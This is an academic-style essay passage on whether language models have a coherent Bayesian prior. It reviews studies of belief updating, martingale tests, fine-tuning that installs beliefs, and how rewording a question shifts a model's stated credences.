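A reporting habit can also rescale the log-odds an agent gives, as temperature does for a language model. Suppose Ruth gives odds of 1:2 for rain before any view of the weather, 3:2 after a rainy view and 1:6 after a dry one. She may have a prior of 0.33 and think a rainy view is three times as likely when it rains as when it doesn't. Or she may have a prior of 0.20, think a rainy view is nine times as likely, and report the square root of her odds because she avoids extreme numbers. Both descriptions produce the same answers,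 so only a different kind of answer, such as a choice between bets, could help to separate them.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, estimate some of these habits instead of assuming they are absent. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. Because the observer knows every result the player has seen, the observer can calculate the correct posterior. Guiomar and colleagues then fit separate terms for imperfect memory, for a preference for particular buttons, and for how strongly the final choice favours the button most likely to be biased. The last term is a power, κ, to which the player raises the posterior odds before choosing. If κ is 1, the player samples from the posterior.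 As κ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the most likely button.

With this approach, an observer doesn't have to decide in advance whether an agent samples. If Ruth's posterior odds for rain are 9:4, she says "rain" 69 per cent of the time when κ is 1 and 92 per cent of the time when κ is 3. However, a response rule fitted to a model's quick answers could be wrong for the same model when it reasons at length. Across eight models, longer reasoning before each answer reduced the loss from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points.

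Guiomar and colleagues assume that every player initially considers the four buttons equally likely to be biased, so their model treats any standing preference for button A as a habit. The preference could also come from a belief that A is usually the biased button. To distinguish the two, the observer could ask some players which button is least likely to be biased. Players with a habit of pressing A would often choose it here too, while those who believe A is biased would rarely choose it.

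### Checking a recovered prior

A first check is to simulate an agent with a known prior and see whether the method recovers it. Cheng and colleagues did this with an artificial prior over the 26 cipher shifts, evidence that favoured shifts of 12 or 18, and added noise. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true prior, while a plain average of the answers gave those two shifts too much probability. Cheng and colleagues supplied the evidence terms to the method, so the test confirms that the calculation is right when the observer knows those terms but gives little indication of how well it works when the observer has to guess them.

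The simulation is more informative if the simulated agent breaks one of the method's assumptions. Iterated learning recovers Ruth's prior of 0.2 perfectly if she samples, but it returns 0.5 if she always names the most likely weather. An observer who simulated only agents that sample would not discover this error.

A recovered prior should also predict answers to questions that the observer didn't use to estimate it. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. In the chains, GPT-4 saw how many of 16 DNA fragments exposed to the protein, and of 16 others, had an active gene, and estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions affected it. Zhu and Griffiths then asked for new judgements about groups of 8, 16 and 32 fragments and compared predictions from three priors. One was the prior recovered from the chains, one was flat,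 and one, which psychologists had proposed for people, favoured a few strong causes. The typical errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were these:

| The protein's effect | Recovered prior | Flat prior | Few strong causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the gene on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Switches the gene off | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The recovered prior did slightly better than the flat one in the first case and slightly worse in the second, although its predictions correlated better with the judgements in both. The figures support the claim that the recovered prior is about as good as a flat one and better than one designed for people. This is weaker than Zhu and Griffiths's conclusion that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior.

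BBQ would allow a similar test of Cheng and colleagues' priors, because it has a second version of its questions that includes enough information to settle the answer. An observer could estimate the prior from the questions without that information, combine it with the added evidence, and predict the model's probabilities on the second version. The experiments so far leave out the second version, so nobody knows whether the estimated priors affect a model's answers when the questions include such evidence.

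If an estimated prior reflects the agent's beliefs and not just how the question was asked, different tasks should yield the same one. The students' predictions of pharaohs' reigns were too high for the true distribution, in which β is about 9.3, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned. Their median answer, 30 years, corresponds to a β of 17.9. Using this value raises the predicted total for a pharaoh who had already ruled for 11 years from about 17 years to 23, and brings the model close to the original predictions. The direct and indirect questions thus gave evidence of the same mistaken prior, though in different groups of people. The response rule also needs checking across tasks, because GPT-4o mini seemed to scale up what it was shown when asked about coins but not when asked about life spans.

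The last check is whether a model without a prior would explain the answers just as well. MinK explained the students' medians just as well but failed when individuals answered a chain of questions. For GPT-4o mini and coins, the scaling rule explains the results better than any prior does. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, argue that post hoc choices undermine Bayesian models of the mind in general. An observer who chooses the prior, the likelihood and the response rule after seeing the answers can make a Bayesian model fit almost anything, as the three equally good priors for time on hold suggest. The comparison is fair only if the observer fixes the likelihood and the response rule beforehand and gives the rival model the same number of adjustable parameters.

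## How consistently language models update on evidence

Any method of estimating a prior assumes that the agent has one. This is hard to check with people, because Ruth can't forget a rainy street before she looks at a dry one. It is easier to check with language models, because an observer can open a new conversation for each body of evidence, and every conversation starts with the same model in the same state. The observer can therefore collect the responses that the dispositional account requires and test whether one prior yields them all.

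### Correlation, size and coherence

Researchers may find that a model's updates correlate with those Bayes' theorem requires, that they match them in size, or that all the model's credences fit together. These findings are easy to confuse. Suppose two language models each start with even odds of rain. By their own likelihoods, a rainy-looking street should multiply the odds by 9 and a low barometer should multiply them by 3. If the two signs are independent given the weather, together they should multiply the odds by 27. The models actually multiply their odds as follows:

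| | Rainy street | Low barometer | Street, then barometer | Barometer, then street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 9 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Model A | 3 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Model B | 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

Model A's shifts in log-odds are always half the correct size, so they correlate perfectly with the correct shifts. Model B updates by exactly the right amount on a single piece of evidence. But if it receives the barometer evidence first, the street evidence only triples its odds, so its final credence depends on the order in which it receives the evidence.

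Model B has no ur-prior, provided that the order of the evidence tells it nothing about the weather. Model A's credences about rain fit a prior on which a rainy street has a likelihood ratio of 3, but they don't fit the likelihoods that Model A itself gives. Those likelihoods are also credences, because they are what Model A would expect to see if it knew the weather. We can conclude that one prior fits a model only if its credences, including its likelihoods, are coherent across all the evidence tested.

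### Coherence before any new evidence

An ur-prior must yield coherent credences on each body of evidence, so an observer can begin by keeping the evidence fixed and asking about related propositions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy, cold, both or either. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

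P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

The errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the sums were from zero. Larger models came closer to coherence, but none achieved it. One explanation for the pattern is that the speaker has coherent credences but pulls every answer towards a half. Suppose the pull turns a credence of c into an answer of 0.8c + 0.1. Credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the three propositions above are coherent, but the answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum is 0.10 instead of zero. An observer who knew the strength of the pull could undo it and recover the coherent credences. However, Zhu and Griffiths concede that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the answers, predicts the same broad patterns.

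A pull towards a half leaves the sum of P(A) and P(not A) at 1, so it can't explain cases where the sum is different. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested that sum. They wrote 517 uncertain claims with the help of GPT-4o, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version, and asked seven models for their confidence in each statement. For 59 per cent of the claims GPT-4o saw, the sum of its average answers to the claim and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.10. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figure was 94 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

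GPT-4o also gave the narrower claim a lower probability than the original in only 66 per cent of cases. This figure probably overstates its incoherence, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and a model that rounds to the nearest 5 per cent will often give two similar claims the same number. But rounding can't easily explain why the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to more than 0.10 above or below 1, and averaging five answers to each question should have removed much of the random variation. If we take the numbers literally, these models had no ur-prior even before they received new evidence. The most an observer could recover is the rational prior that best fits their answers, or a prior combined with some habit of answering.

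### Comparing updates with a model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating itself. They built a set of questions in ten categories. Each category had at least five rival answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening passages of conversation. For two rival answers c1 and c2 and a piece of evidence x, they compared

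expected update = log of P(x | c1) / P(x | c2)

observed update = log-odds of c1 against c2 after x − log-odds before x.

A Bayesian's observed update always equals the expected one. Imran and colleagues measured the priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations, so a model could not adjust one figure to fit another. They read all three from the probabilities that the model gave to the relevant words. The models were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. Each faced 6,460 comparisons, with these results for four of them:

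| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The slope is the observed change in log-odds for each unit of expected change, and would be 1 for a model that updates consistently. Llama's slope of 0.46 means that when its own likelihoods implied multiplying the odds by 9, it typically multiplied them by about 2.7. A quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction.

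Larger models did better, and the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was 0.91. But the score is itself a correlation, so this mainly suggests that larger models are better at telling strong evidence from weak. The slope improved much less with size. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the earlier test measured the size of errors, which can penalise models that make more confident predictions.

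Measurement error in the likelihoods flattens the slope, so it might partly explain why the slopes are low. If the errors in the expected and observed updates are independent, the true slope is at most the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For Llama, that limit is 0.457/0.739², or 0.84, so its updates were too small even after the largest possible correction for measurement error.

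It is less clear that the likelihoods measure what the model would expect to see. Each one is the probability of a particular sentence, but a wet street could be reported in many different sentences. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower when the model assigned the sentence a low probability, and they don't claim that word probabilities measure belief accurately. At face value, their results show that, for every model they tested, no single prior fits both the likelihoods and the posteriors. An observer who discarded the likelihoods might still find a prior that fits the rest, as with Model A, but that prior would conflict with the model's own likelihoods for the evidence.

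### Testing coherence without knowing the prior

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used a test that requires neither the prior nor the likelihoods. It relies on the principle that revealed the problem with Ruth's response to a dry street: a conditionalizing agent's present credence is the weighted average of her possible later ones. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

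Take the raven-watcher who learns from experience. After two black ravens, his credence that the third is black is 3/4. If it is black, his credence that the fourth is black will rise to 4/5, and if it isn't, it will fall to 3/5. The average is

3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4,

so on average he expects to make the same prediction about the fourth raven as he now makes about the third. The other raven-watcher, who always says 1/2, also passes. The observer doesn't have to know which prior an agent has to apply the test.

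To test a language model, the observer shows it a series of observations and asks for a prediction. The observer then draws an outcome at random from that prediction, adds it to the series as if it had happened, and asks again. If the model updates consistently, its average prediction over many runs should not change as outcomes are added. The outcomes have to come from the model's own predictions because, with real outcomes, even a coherent agent's predictions could drift if its prior were mistaken, as Ruth's would if she moved to a much wetter town.

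Falck and colleagues tried this on models from 2020 to 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT. After seeing 50 zeros and ones, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian for the next 25 steps, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 steps, they left that range more often. When the observations were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 failed even over shorter runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the observations were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that the way these models learn from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

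Some of the failures over long runs may be due to occasional slips. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step, about 22 per cent of 25-step runs and 63 per cent of 100-step runs will contain a slip. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept most runs short and made their measures less sensitive to outliers. Failures over short runs are therefore better evidence that the models update inconsistently.

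But a model can fail this test and still have a prior that fits its predictions. A model that writes from left to right gives a probability to every possible text, and its prediction of the next word is that probability function conditionalized on the words so far. In this sense, every such model has an ur-prior over texts. It can still fail because the test compares predictions for the next observation and a later one, and a coherent agent can have different expectations for the two. For example, someone who thinks a coin is wearing down in a way that increasingly favours heads will expect more heads among later tosses.

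So the test rules out only priors under which the order of the observations is irrelevant. Assuming that order is irrelevant is reasonable for patients in a trial, because their order in the records carries no information. But the model may fail the test because it believes that order matters, and an observer who allowed for such beliefs could still fit a prior to its behaviour. The observer has the same choice here as with the dates in Ruth's diary.

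Passing the martingale test also doesn't show that a model has a prior. The scaling rule that GPT-4o mini seemed to follow in Cui and Yu's coin experiment gives heads a probability of 0.7 after seven heads in ten tosses. After the next toss, the proportion of heads will be 8/11 or 7/11, and its expected value is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7. The rule therefore passes the test, although it uses no prior about coins.

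### Replies and newer results

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these models respond to order when they shouldn't, but argue that we should ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They measured the loss in bits, where a fair coin toss carries one bit of information, after mixing a small uniform component into the models' predictions to avoid huge penalties for near-zero probabilities. After 256 zeros and ones, the loss per observation was 0.020 bits higher than an ideal Bayesian's for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 0.011 bits higher for the 14-billion-parameter version. When there were few examples, the models were also closer to the Bayesian than to a rule that only repeats the frequencies seen so far.

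This is a good defence of the models as predictors, but we can learn little about their priors from the results after 256 observations. Suppose 179 of 256 tosses landed heads. An agent who initially considered every bias equally likely would give the next toss a 0.698 chance of heads. An agent who initially expected a fair coin as strongly as if she had already seen ten heads and ten tails would give it 0.685. These predictions differ by less than 0.001 bits, so a model that is 0.011 bits from the ideal could be approximating either agent. To tell them apart, an observer needs predictions made after only a few tosses, when the prior still has a noticeable effect.

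Models' beliefs also change in predictable ways when they reason about open questions. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model, usually GPT-4o, rated how confident each model sounded at successive steps of its reasoning. The researchers then calculated how strongly the starting belief predicted the change in belief. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict the change. But when models reasoned step by step, higher starting beliefs went with larger increases in 51 of 54 set-ups. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 more at each step than one that starts at 0.1.

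Random errors in the ratings can't explain this result. If the judge rated a starting belief too high by chance, the belief would seem to fall at the next step, which would make the slope negative. However, if the judge rated longer arguments as more confident, the slope could be positive even if the model's beliefs stayed the same. He et al. found that other judges, including two people, broadly agreed with GPT-4o, but they could all share this tendency.

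Models do much better when they can calculate the answer. In two guessing tasks studied in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without reasoning gave credences far from the correct posteriors after only a few pieces of evidence. Modern reasoning models stayed close to them however much evidence they received. These models worked out the likelihoods, applied Bayes' theorem and checked the result at great length, and most of their errors were arithmetic mistakes.

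Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing agreement in size across a whole series of evidence. It also suggests that some older results are out of date, since the models that did badly in 2024 mostly had to answer without reasoning first. But carrying out a calculation correctly doesn't show that a model's other credences fit together. DeepSeek R1, which He and colleagues tested, also reasons before answering, yet its beliefs still drifted in the direction of its starting opinions on questions where it had no likelihoods to look up or work out.

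### Whether training reveals a prior or gives a new one

If a model's credences don't fit a single prior, researchers can train the model until they do. It is then unclear whether the model had that prior before the training.

Training can produce a prior where there was none. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained small networks of the kind that underlies language models on strings of zeros and ones. Each string came from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random. They then had a trained network generate long strings from an empty prompt and recorded the proportion of ones in each. The proportions were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, like the biases in training. When the prompt instead contained 5 ones and 27 zeros, the proportions closely matched the correct posterior. This check is stricter than comparing single predictions, because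 quite different priors can give the same single prediction.

Even here, a network's prior can differ from the one in the training data. Suppose the training strings are produced by flipping coins from a fixed list. A network that remembered the list would make the best predictions, but if the list is long enough, networks behave as if a coin could have any bias. With lists of moderate length, they may behave this way at first and later rely on the list, so a network's prior can change even while its training data keep coming from the same source. Other researchers had already reported both effects, and Aswadi and colleagues found them in the priors and posteriors they recovered.

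The best evidence about fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on a particular task, comes from *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies three versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights. After each of five rounds, the assistant learns which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version was not fine-tuned, another was fine-tuned on the user's true choices, and the third was fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, which are sometimes wrong because the evidence is limited.

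The version that learned from the Bayesian agreed with its recommendation in 84 per cent of cases, against 69 per cent for the version that learned from true choices. The original version did little better than chance (33 per cent). Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect the two fine-tuned versions, as coherence requires. But the percentages compare only each version's top recommendation with the Bayesian's, and different credences can lead to the same recommendation.

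Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple probes to read the Bayesian's beliefs about the user from each version's internal activity. The probes worked best on the version trained on the Bayesian and recovered almost nothing from the original. The researchers then replaced part of the activity with a pattern that stood for a different belief about the user. The Bayesian-trained version usually changed its recommendation when it should and kept it when it should, with a balanced score of 0.77. The version trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. The Bayesian-trained version therefore used its internal information about the user's preferences, at least in part, to make recommendations.

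They conclude that Bayesian fine-tuning "installs" beliefs in the model. The probes failed on the original version, which supports this, though a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. They also cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly changes how models express what they already encode. One could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one model on the advice of Bayesians with different priors. If each copy acquired its own teacher's prior, the training would have supplied it, whereas a leaning that all the copies kept, say towards cheap flights, probably belonged to the original model.

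The case that a model's behaviour reveals a prior is stronger when there is no teacher. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while seeing their earlier answers. In their main example, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a coherent "true" belief that the model can't reach immediately. They then fine-tuned the models to make early predictions match later ones, which greatly reduced the drift.

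The researchers' own figures weaken the case that the settled answers are the model's true beliefs. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 chose the right answer 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but the answer it favoured over a long run was right only 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy over the long run returned to 78 per cent when the run began with five answers that the model had given separately. Repetition seems able to move a model away from its first opinion and towards a worse one. The researchers could also have made the model more coherent by training the later predictions to match the first. Several coherent functions may lie close to a set of incoherent answers, and the training method determines which one the model adopts, much as an observer's measure of distance determines which rational fit is closest.

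There are two reasons to doubt the alternative view that a fine-tuned model keeps its ur-prior and has merely learned from the training examples as evidence. First, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that agreement with a Bayesian's predictions doesn't show that training works by conditionalization over a network's weights. Second, in the flight task, fine-tuning gave the model no information about the next user it would meet, but it changed what the model would infer from that user's choices. On the dispositional account, this is a change of ur-prior. On the functional account, no single function fits the model both before and after fine-tuning, unless the observer counts the training as part of the model's evidence. A prior recovered from the fine-tuned model is therefore a poor guide to the original model's prior, which an observer has to measure before fine-tuning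 starts.

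## When rewording a question changes the answer

A language model may answer a question differently when the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same and the model has received no new evidence or further training. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.2 when asked "Did it rain in Leeds yesterday?", but 0.8 when asked in a new conversation "Is it true that it rained in Leeds yesterday?"

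If these figures are the model's credences, it has no ur-prior. Write E for its evidence, which is the same in both conversations. An ur-prior would have to satisfy both

up(rain | E) = 0.2 and up(rain | E) = 0.8.

On the functional account, the model has the same evidence but different credences in the two conversations, so no function of the evidence can match both. On the dispositional account, the observer can't begin to recover a prior, because there is no single credence that the model is disposed to adopt on E. The problem would remain even if the model's responses to other evidence were perfectly coherent.

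Keeling and Street argue that wording poses a problem for any rule that derives credences from token probabilities. They point out that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so a rule that relies on one of these questions arbitrarily favours it over the other. They allow that an observer might combine the answers to many wordings, but they would want an independent reason to think that the result reflects the model's credences.

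### Chance, wording and roles

Two answers can also differ by chance. If the observer asks each question about Leeds 100 times at a temperature of 1 and counts 50 answers of "yes" to one and 54 to the other, the difference can be explained by chance, because counts of this size typically vary by about five in either direction. Chance is very unlikely to explain counts of 20 and 80. The observer can measure chance variation by repeating one prompt, or avoid it by reading the token probabilities directly. Condi, the meteorologist who moves unpredictably between two responses, varies in this way, whereas the model in the Leeds example reliably gives a different answer to each wording.

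Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by a change in wording or format that carries no relevant evidence. Synonyms, the order of the options and the required reply format can all have this effect. But some small changes do carry evidence. "Did it rain again yesterday?" implies that it had rained before, and "Did it really rain yesterday?" suggests that someone doubts it.

Assigning the model a role can change whose opinion the prompt asks for. If the prompt begins "You are a farmer who always expects drought", a low probability of rain may be the correct answer for that farmer. Like the statement Robin read from a worksheet, it needn't be the model's own assertion. The observer therefore has to decide whether both prompts ask for the same party's opinion before treating two answers as inconsistent.

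### How large the effects are

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how format affected the answers of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They studied the values that models express, not their credences, but format could affect both. One experiment used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life. They varied only the order of the four options and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. They set the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose its most likely answer every time, and averaged three runs, so chance can explain little of the variation.

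For comparison, the answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation between countries of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often had a larger effect than that on the models' answers.

A temperature of zero can make format seem more important than it is, though. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.51 to "rather important" and 0.49 to "not very important". If a new format shifts 0.02 from the first to the second, the model's answer changes every time, although its probabilities have hardly changed. An observer would have to measure the probabilities to find out how much they depend on format.

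In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two opposite styles, for example one individualist and one collectivist, so a model's ratings could reveal which of the two values it favoured. Khan and colleagues tested six such contrasts and varied how they asked for the ratings:

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Contrasts with p below 0.01 |
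|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Role: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons or not | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The effects in different rows are not strictly comparable, because Khan and colleagues used one measure for changes with two versions and another for changes with three. Some of the changes also altered more than the format. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the other two roles had no such description. Role had its largest effect on the contrast between long-term and short-term thinking, and a manager at such an organisation might reasonably prefer the long-term letter. In the prompt that required reasons, the instructions put the reasons before the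 rating but the answer template put the rating first, so it is unclear how much the models reasoned before they rated.

Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair of 11 countries. When they removed the neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. They take this as a sign that a model largely constructs its answers in response to how researchers ask. But anyone with a very slight preference might also say "no preference" when they can and reveal the preference when they can't, so both sets of answers could come from one ranking. An observer of credences must likewise decide whether to allow "I don't know".

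Newer models have replaced all five of these, so the effects may be smaller or larger today. But the experiments show that an observer can't assume the effects are negligible, and has to measure them for the model and questions being studied.

### Counting the wording as evidence

An observer can restore the ur-prior by counting the wording as part of the evidence. The model then has different evidence in the two conversations, so a single function can give rain a probability of 0.2 given one wording and 0.8 given the other. This is sometimes the right description, as with "Did it rain again yesterday?", because people learn from how others phrase things. An observer who ignored this would wrongly judge them inconsistent.

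In the Leeds example, though, the wording would have to be very strong evidence. The model's odds of rain are 1:4 after one question and 4:1 after the other, a 16-fold difference. If the model is conditionalizing on the wording, then under its prior the odds of someone asking "Is it true that it rained?" instead of "Did it rain?" must be 16 times as high after a wet day as after a dry one, and it is hard to think of any reason why they would be.

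The observer can test whether the model expects this. One way is to tell the model that a visitor to Leeds asked a local "Is it true that it rained yesterday?", and see whether this raises the model's credence in rain as much as being asked the question does. If it doesn't, the wording is probably affecting the answer in some way other than as evidence about the weather. Without a test like this, the observer could explain away any inconsistency by adding a proposition to the evidence.

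Wording is always evidence for a language model, because its task is to predict text. In the texts it learned from, "is it true that" may well come before "yes" more often than "did" does. A model that writes from left to right always has an ur-prior over texts, but this ur-prior is about which words will come next. It could be perfectly coherent even if the model's answers about rain in Leeds depended entirely on the phrasing, so it doesn't provide the prior about the weather that the observer was looking for.

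### Averaging over wordings

Another option is to ask the question in many ways and average the answers. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* treats prompt formatting as an auxiliary factor, one that affects a system's performance independently of the ability under study. An observer can average over such factors, weighting each possibility by its probability. Researchers know a good deal about the factors that affect people's performance, such as attention, motivation and the limits of memory. They know much less about how formatting affects language models, so it is unclear which wordings to include and how to weight them.

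The kind of average matters too. Suppose the observer now adds to both prompts that the pavements in Leeds were wet this morning, which the model considers four times as likely if it rained as if it didn't. Under each wording, the model updates exactly as it should:

| | "Did it rain?" | "Is it true that it rained?" | Ordinary average | Average in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
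| After the evidence | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

By Bayes' theorem, a credence of 0.50 should rise to 0.80. An observer who looked only at the ordinary averages would see a rise to 0.72 and conclude that the model had treated the wet pavements as only 2.6 times as likely after rain as without it. The model would seem to update too little, even though it had updated correctly. This error grows as the wording has more effect on the answer. If the two wordings had started at 0.05 and 0.95, the ordinary average would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.58, as if the evidence were 1.4 times as likely after rain.

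Averaging in log-odds avoids this because the evidence adds the same amount, about 1.39, to the log-odds under each wording, and therefore to their average. To measure how strongly a model responds to evidence, an observer should calculate the update separately for each wording or average in log-odds. Averaging credences first can itself produce an apparent failure to update.

This doesn't show that the model's credence in rain was 0.50 to begin with. The model never gave that answer, and averaging the credences gives the same result as averaging the log-odds only because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from a half. The two averages generally differ, and choosing between them means choosing whether to measure distance by squared differences in credence or in log-odds.

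Nor is 0.72 wrong for every purpose. Suppose the model expects wet pavements with probability 0.8 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. Under the wording that starts at 0.2, its overall probability for wet pavements is 0.32, and under the other it is 0.68. Someone who wasn't sure which of two advisers to trust, and heard these forecasts from them, would trust the second more after seeing the wet pavements. Her credence in rain would then be

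0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80.

If users choose between the wordings by tossing a coin, wet pavements don't make either wording more common, so the average answer users receive will be 0.72. An observer who wants to predict those answers should use the ordinary average instead of reweighting the wordings as if they were rival advisers.

Averaging log-odds also causes problems when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the observer tells a model that someone has left an umbrella in the hall, the car or the office. One wording produces credences of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another produces 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. If the observer averages the log-odds for each place separately, the results are 0.50, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to only 0.68. Averaging the logarithms of the credences and rescaling the results to add up to 1 is coherent and still updates correctly on evidence, but it raises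 the hall to 0.78, although both wordings put it at 0.50. The ordinary average of the credences gives a sensible 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but distorts the updates.

Both kinds of average also hide cases where the wording affects how the model weighs evidence. If the wet pavements multiplied the odds by 16 under one wording and left them unchanged under the other, the log-odds average would again suggest a factor of 4. The observer would then report that the model updates correctly, even though it updates incorrectly under both wordings.

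### Choosing a standard prompt

Scientists often measure things under standard conditions, and an observer could measure a model's credences the same way. The standard prompt might contain a plainly worded question, assign no role, and give the model room to reason before it answers. The observer would then treat answers to other prompts as distorted measurements of the same credence.

There is a reasonable argument for letting the model reason before it answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which someone can have without thinking of them, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. Ruth may believe that rain was forecast without having it in mind when a friend asks about the weather. If something similar is true of a model, a short question may draw on only part of what is relevant to the answer. Reasoning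 could bring in the rest, and the answer would then depend less on the wording.

But reasoning can also lead a model away from its first opinion for no good reason, and the earlier finding that models' beliefs drift in the direction they started from is a reason for caution. Keeling and Street's complaint about arbitrariness also applies, because someone who prefers quick answers can say that reasoning is the distortion.

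The best way to defend a standard prompt is to show that the answers it produces predict behaviour in other tasks. Suppose a model planning a walk must choose between a path that floods after rain and a longer, dry one, without being asked how likely rain was. If its choices across many such tasks fit a credence of 0.2 much better than 0.8, the observer has a reason to prefer the wording that gave 0.2. If its choices fit 0.2 in some tasks and 0.8 in others, no single prompt should be the standard for all of them.

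Researchers should not use these tasks to choose the prompt, because they could easily try twenty wordings and keep the one with the tidiest results. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before running an experiment, as social scientists now often do, and that they try to make their own results fail. For a recovered prior, this would mean publishing the prompt in advance and then looking for paraphrases that change the answer.

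### Sets of priors and priors for roles

The observer could assign the model a set of priors instead of choosing one wording, with one function that gives rain a probability of 0.2 and another that gives it 0.8. Conditionalizing each function on the news about the pavements gives 0.50 and 0.94, so the set records the model's responses without averaging them. Bayesians already use such sets for agents who are undecided between several ways of weighing evidence.

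The model is probably not undecided in that sense. A person torn between 0.2 and 0.8 would probably hesitate or decline to give a number, and rewording the question wouldn't settle her mind. The model gives a definite answer to each question and shows no sign of the other answer. A set also doesn't predict which answer the model will give unless the observer adds a rule that connects wordings to functions. The predictions would then come mostly from the rule, which would need a new entry for every new paraphrase. A third wording might produce 0.95, so the limits of the set depend on how many wordings the observer happened to try.

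A separate prior for each role is more promising, because roles are fewer than wordings and often last for a whole conversation. If the agent is playing a farmer who fears drought, for example, the observer can test whether the farmer's credences fit one prior across different bodies of evidence, and whether that prior stays the same when the questions are reworded. If both are true, one prior predicts many answers. But if a small change to the farmer's instructions produces a different prior, the results still depend on wording, now in the description of the role rather than in the question.

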